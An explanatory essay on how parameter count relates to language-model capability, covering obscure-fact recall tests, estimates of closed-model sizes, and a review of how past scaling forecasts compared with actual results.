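The strongest evidence that size matters comes from tests of obscure facts, such as the founding year of a small university, which a model can't work out by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests this with questions at seven levels of obscurity. The easiest questions cover facts such as the capital of Portugal, and some of the hardest cover computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose 15.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The logarithm of size explained 91 percent of the variation in scores.

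That figure is probably somewhat too high because of how the author, Bojie Li, chose the questions. Li sorted them using six models, most of them ordered by known size, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removes some of the evidence against an effect of size. But Li also cites an earlier study of rare facts in a single model family, BLOOM, in which the logarithm of size explained 98 percent of the variation.

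Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the code for the first version of the paper and found that the share explained ranged from 78 to 92 percent depending on the scoring. They flagged 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. The relationship held after their corrections, and a later revision of the paper dropped 89 questions and simplified the scoring.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in recall, and active parameters explained 41 percent. This fits the training experiments in which adding experts improved memory. Reasoning before answering raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs, much less than it does on other tests, and did not raise them at all on the most obscure questions. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer, usually scored only about one point higher than the standard ones.

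The densing law does not hold on this test of obscure facts. If it did, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year. Li estimates a gain of 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence reanalysed the original data in several other ways and got the same result each time. They reject Li's conclusion that this refutes the law in general, because Xiao and colleagues tested it on exams, reasoning, maths and code. Their reading is sound, and it means a small new model can match a large old one at maths while knowing far fewer facts.

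Ilić and Gignac's results are compatible with this, even though their separate factor for reading and knowledge had a correlation of only 0.11 with parameter count. That factor measures what remains after removing the general factor, which already includes much of what the models know. Their tests were also multiple-choice exams on widely taught subjects, where models of moderate size can already know most of the answers.

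Newer models show the same split. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on overall intelligence, and that Qwen beat GPT-5's medium setting by 55 to 46 on agentic tests. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen scored −42 and Gemma −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Scores can be negative because wrong answers lose points, so part of this gap may come from Qwen and Gemma guessing more often. The gap matters less when a model can search for information, as LaMDA could.

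Larger models also do better on a wider range of problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than those with at most 10 billion on 715 of 1,485 problems, while the smaller models did better on 115. Another 402 hardly separated the models, mostly because every model got them right. A benchmark with many such easy questions makes small models look closer in ability to large ones than they are.

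The strongest open models are still very large. In April 2026, the top three all had more than a trillion parameters (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third overall, behind two closed models, and that its developer, Moonshot AI, also credited a 250 percent gain in computing efficiency. Developers with the most resources evidently still expect extra parameters to be worth their cost, but they also improve training, so Kimi's lead over other open models can't be attributed to size alone.

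### The sizes of closed models

GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Reports put the count at 1.8 trillion. The leading closed models since then also lack published counts, so outsiders have to estimate them.

One method estimates a model's size from its speed and price. A larger model needs more computation and memory traffic per token, so a model that is served quickly and cheaply is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* modelled the cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4 at different speeds. It concluded that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, probably had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as GPT-4, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, and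 Epoch put it at about 400 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*.

Li's method uses factual recall instead, and its results are much less stable. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after correcting the scoring and removing bad questions, but they present that figure as a sign of problems with the method, not as a better estimate. Li's revision gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, a gap that arises mainly because the later model declined to answer more often.

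The two methods also give different results for how much OpenAI's models shrank. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent on Li's test and GPT-4o scored 65.4, which correspond to about 630 and 390 billion parameters on the revised scale. By that measure, GPT-4o has more than half of GPT-4's capacity for facts, while Epoch estimates that it has an eighth of the parameters. Better training could have helped GPT-4o store more facts per parameter, or either estimate could be wrong.

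Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capability index. The biggest open models have a few trillion parameters, so this rough comparison suggests that closed models don't need to be vastly larger to reach their scores, though they could be.

Falling prices are weak evidence of falling size. Xiao and colleagues point out that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop in 20 months. Their doubling time implies that the model size needed fell about 67-fold over that period. Even if their law is exactly right, the remaining factor of 4 must have come from elsewhere, and they credit faster memory access and software that skips unneeded calculations. Cheaper chips or lower profit margins could also cut prices without any change to the model.

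Speed is also hard to interpret. In measurements listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the delay before GPT-5.6 starts to answer grows with the square of the prompt's length, while Claude 5's delay grows almost in proportion to length. Two models of equal size could therefore run at very different speeds on long documents.

Price is a poor guide to size, even among open models, whose parameter counts are known. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has eight times as many total parameters as Qwen3.5 122B and four times as many active ones, but Artificial Analysis lists it at $0.18 and the Qwen model at $0.68. K2 Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, is listed as free.

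## Capability forecasts from size, checked against results

Comparisons of existing models show how size and ability have been related so far. Forecasting is a harder test of that relationship, because forecasters can't choose the models, the ability metric or the variable it is plotted against after seeing the results. Since 2020, people have tried to predict what larger models would do, using parameter counts, brain sizes, training compute, loss and scores on other tests.

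### Two readings of GPT-3

The best-known early forecast came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Gwern argued that simple networks become much more capable when they are made larger and trained on more data with more compute, with little need for new ideas. Gwern had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and was still on the trend, so Gwern predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be worth building. Gwern wrote that many benchmarks, such as WinoGrande (which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to), "would fall by 10t parameters".

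The reasoning was that to predict text very well, a model has to acquire the abilities needed to write it. It learns spelling and common phrases first, then harder abilities that barely lower its average loss. Gwern calculates that always getting "he" and "she" right, rather than guessing, would improve a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A tiny fall in loss can therefore reflect an important new ability, but it doesn't show which one. In the essay, Gwern asks what larger models would learn and answers, "I don't know."

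In his essay, Gwern made one numerical forecast. With 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, a hypothetical GPT-4 would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, or by 28 percent. He treats this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he says halved the loss. But he gives GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3) and GPT-3's in natural-log units. Converted to the same units, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so GPT-3 lowered it by only about 25 percent, slightly less than the reduction forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's loss on comparable text, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

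The WinoGrande forecast held up fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 87.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If reports that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters are right, it reached that score with far fewer than 10 trillion.

After the Chinchilla results, Gwern stopped expecting parameter counts to keep rising. In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model, and that developers would train models of that size more fully. The prediction about PaLM looks right for models with published sizes. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and the trillion-parameter open models of 2026 are mixtures of experts. Gwern later said the most important miss was the forecast that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models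 directly.

Writing in July 2021, Nostalgebraist accepted much of the enthusiasts' argument, agreeing that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of human abilities. The dispute was about how quickly models would get smarter with scale. The trend would matter soon if a tenfold increase made a model noticeably smarter, but never if that took a hundred tenfold increases. Nostalgebraist saw no new kind of intelligence in GPT-3 and predicted that its successors would be "impactful, but banal", automating routine language tasks without being smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't.

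Nostalgebraist reasoned partly from how training works. The loss penalises a model most where its predictions are worst, so extra capacity should go to its weakest areas first, and every skill should improve gradually. He knew of only one exception, arithmetic. But a note added in November 2021 mentions early BIG-bench results, including two tasks on which scores rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

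GPT-4 provided a test of both views. The table shows some of its exam results beside those of GPT-3.5.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, percentile | about 10th | about 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission), percentile | about 40th | about 88th |
| GRE verbal, percentile | about 63rd | about 99th |
| GRE writing, percentile | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP Calculus BC, grade out of 5 | 1 | 4 |
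| AMC 12 (school maths contest), out of 150 | 30 | 60 |
| AMC 10 (for younger students), out of 150 | 36 | 30 |
| Hard LeetCode programming problems, out of 45 | 0 | 3 |

"Banal" is a poor description of a rise from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of bar exam candidates. Nostalgebraist was closer to right about abstract reasoning, at least in 2023. GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10, which is what guessing would earn on a test of 25 five-option questions worth 6 points each. But the prediction that little would come of models' reasoning has proved wrong. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI could often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results were easy to check.

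Some of that progress came from methods that developers adopted later, especially training models to reason at length before answering. Missing these methods isn't a flaw in a forecast about larger models. The methods don't explain the whole error, because PaLM's maths scores and GPT-4's exam results came before them. OpenAI also found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning on human feedback, so those abilities came mainly from pre-training. It is unknown how much parameter count contributed to them, because OpenAI kept the model's size, data and compute secret.

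### Comparisons with brains

In a 2021 discussion published as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability in people at 0.3 to 0.4. Brain volume would then explain 9 to 16 percent of the variation in ability, compared with the 29 percent that parameter count explained in Ilić and Gignac's sample of language models.

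Comparisons between species depend on what is measured. An elephant's brain weighs about 2.5 times as much as a person's and has three times as many neurons, but 98 percent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, probably to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex weighs half as much as the elephant's but has three times as many neurons. Brain mass also grows faster than neuron number in some groups of animals. By the exponents Shulman cites, a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another rodent's is about 40 times heavier, while the same difference between primates makes the brain about 13 times heavier.

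Shulman concluded that the biological evidence was consistent with AI researchers' experience that model size, training and reward all matter, but didn't clearly establish that they do. The elephant example is a reason to be cautious about total parameter counts, because a large total can consist mostly of parts that contribute little to the ability in question.

Once 10 trillion parameters became a famous target, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expected someone to train a useless model of that size just for the headline, using a cheap method such as a mixture of experts. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied that a 10-trillion-parameter model should perform as the scaling laws predicted if it was built like earlier models. She needed that condition because the laws describe a particular way of building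 and training models.

The two men also disagreed about GPT-4. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if the model had stayed on the benchmark trend without seeming much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman expected people's impressions to keep improving along with the benchmarks. Human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2 percent of the time on 5,214 user prompts. This result favours Shulman's view, although GPT-3.5 was already better than GPT-3 at following instructions, and the raters compared single answers rather than long conversations.

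Cotra had published the most elaborate forecast of this kind in 2020. In her biological anchors report, she asked how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone would be able to pay for it, as Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* explains. She estimated the compute required in several ways, some based on the brain and one on all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. She then projected the growth of effective compute, which is the number of operations a developer can afford multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use them. Her forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) centred on the 2050s.

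In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the report's inputs with what had happened. The report had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. In a simplified calculation, if the gap to AGI is twelve orders of magnitude, closing it takes about 22 years at the slower rate (12 / log₁₀ 3.6) and about 12 years at the faster one. An analysis that put the measured rates into a later version of Cotra's model moved the model's estimate to about 2030.

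Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation. Her main error was on algorithms, which she expected to become 30 percent more efficient each year. Their efficiency actually tripled each year. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. That is a gain of 68 percent a year, which she lowered because she thought progress on a broader task would be slower. Later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where more improvements remained to be made. Cotra had said that she had studied this part of her forecast least.

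The largest known error in this forecast concerned how much ability developers would get from a given amount of computation. The idea that AGI needs roughly as much computation as a brain remains untested. Astral Codex Ten points out that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible brain-based estimate barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to that review, argues that a method which produces absurd estimates at both ends gives little reason to trust the middle. This is a good objection, because most of the computation counted in the evolutionary estimate took place in nematode worms, and it is hard to see what that has to do with the computation needed to train an AI.

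The reply also credits much of the recent speed-up to models that compute for longer before answering. It estimates that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before it. A commenter objects that long reasoning soon becomes expensive and so won't change the long-run trend. Either way, a forecast based only on the size of the training run would have missed this source of progress.

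### GPT-4's scores, predicted in advance

OpenAI tested a narrower kind of forecast while it was training GPT-4. It trained smaller models by the same method, measured their loss on its own internal code, and fitted

L = aCᵇ + c,

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is a floor like E in the Chinchilla formula. None of the smaller models used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, and its plot shows the final loss very close to the curve. The company gives no numerical error.

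It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. Averaged over problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that work) followed αC⁻ᵏ, where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. Hu and colleagues' formula for success rates has the same form, with model size in place of compute. OpenAI didn't publish its constants, but if k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the average. Halving the negative logarithm for a problem with a 10 percent pass rate would raise that rate to 32 percent.

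OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. It plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The predictions left out the 15 hardest problems. Like PassUntil, the method needs at least one success from every model in the fit, so it can't make predictions for problems that small models never solve, which is where an entirely new ability would appear. OpenAI also acknowledges that some abilities remain hard to predict, and gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, the betting task from the inverse scaling contest. Its smaller models had got worse at the task with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

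A later study suggests that a thousandfold gap in compute is near or past the limit for this kind of forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly fitted a formula for pass rates to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. On the benchmark it examined, the forecasts were useful if the fitted models included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all of them used less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

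### Predicting one test from others

OpenAI's method works for a developer that trains a series of models in the same way. Outsiders have hundreds of finished models from different developers, and the same compute produces different abilities in each model family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses scores on ordinary benchmarks instead of size or compute.

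"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzed the results of 77 base models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. One combination of the scores accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97 percent. The first is close to a general average, while the other two give more weight to reasoning and programming. Within each family, the general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families scored higher than others for the same compute.

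To predict a new task, the method takes a weighted sum of the three scores, z, and turns it into an accuracy:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If z rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, accuracy rises from 2 percent to 12, 50 and 88 percent. Steady improvement in general ability can therefore look like a jump on one task, and a forecaster who has fitted the weights can predict where the jump will occur.

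Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models, none of which took more compute to train than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They used four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. The benchmark scores predicted the stronger models' results much more accurately than either training compute or parameter count did. The team also published its formulas in May 2024, and four months later the predictions held up well on 20 newer models. These included the largest Llama 3.1, which took more than 400 times as much compute to train as any model in the main fit.

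This is impressive, but it differs from OpenAI's achievement. Ruan and colleagues needed Llama 3.1's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict how well it would unscramble words, so the model already had to exist. To forecast an untrained model's performance, they would first have to predict its benchmark scores from compute, and those scores would depend on how efficiently the new model family used compute.

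The method also worked for tasks in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. It accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of such tasks using data only from weaker models, and the predictions relied heavily on programming ability. This evidence is more limited, since the team held out only two models on one collection and one on the other. The team could not run the same test with parameter count because GPT-4's is undisclosed.

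### Predicting a jump before it happens

Forecasting is hardest for a task on which every existing model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started from the finding that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance, and that more fine-tuning data extends this to still weaker models. They measured how the model strength at which scores rise above chance changes as the data shrinks, and used the trend to estimate where it would be with only the few examples in a prompt.

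They describe performance as flat until the pre-training loss, L, falls below a point E, and rising in a straight line after that:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the starting score and A the slope. The point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through

E = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results (C here isn't compute). The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, fitted all the constants together, and then set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

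Snell and colleagues tested this method on MMLU, GSM8K, a common-sense test and a grammar test. On all four, the predicted loss at which performance jumps was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In the best cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the jump.

A margin of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes about 3.7 times as much compute, and lowering it from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times as much. An error of 0.1 could therefore cancel the whole fourfold lead. The researchers also already knew where the jumps were, because larger open models had passed them. Even so, this is one of the few methods that can provide any evidence about a task that no current model can do when prompted.

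The study also found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters performed alike when their pre-training loss was equal, and that fine-tuning shifted the jump in performance by the same amount in all three. Once the loss was known, parameter count did not help predict performance, as Du and colleagues had also found.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The grade depends on which option is most probable, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong ones 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. A larger model gives the right answer 0.20 but one of the wrong ones 0.25. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, 1.61 compared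 with 2.30, but it gets wrong a question that the small model gets right. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options change together as compute grows, and they suggest that forecasters might be able to predict both.

Smooth trends in test scores may be the exception. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also change the trend completely. Successful forecasts for single benchmarks, including OpenAI's, are therefore weak evidence of how scores on another benchmark will change with scale.

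### Which quantity has forecast best

For a developer planning a larger model with the same training method, compute has the best record as a predictor. It predicted loss from models trained with 10,000 times less compute, and programming pass rates from models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less. In 2021, Shulman trusted the scaling laws for another couple of orders of magnitude but not for another ten, which was about right for loss.

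For an outsider comparing models from different companies, scores on other benchmarks are the best predictor, but only once someone has tested the model. Loss is the best guide to when a score will rise above chance, but it has been shown to work only up to about four times the compute of the models used to make the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than a third of the hundredfold step between earlier GPT generations. Parameter count has the weakest record of the four. It predicts well mainly when everything else about training stays the same, and almost everything else has changed since 2020.

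Forecasters in 2026 rely more on measured performance than on size. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used these horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers. This method keeps Cotra's focus on effective compute but uses time horizons instead of a comparison with the brain.

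Measured performance can also mislead forecasters. A forecaster at Redwood Research expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but by 2026 they seemed to be about 20 times as long. Other forecasts have overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the project's detailed scenario of rapid AI progress.
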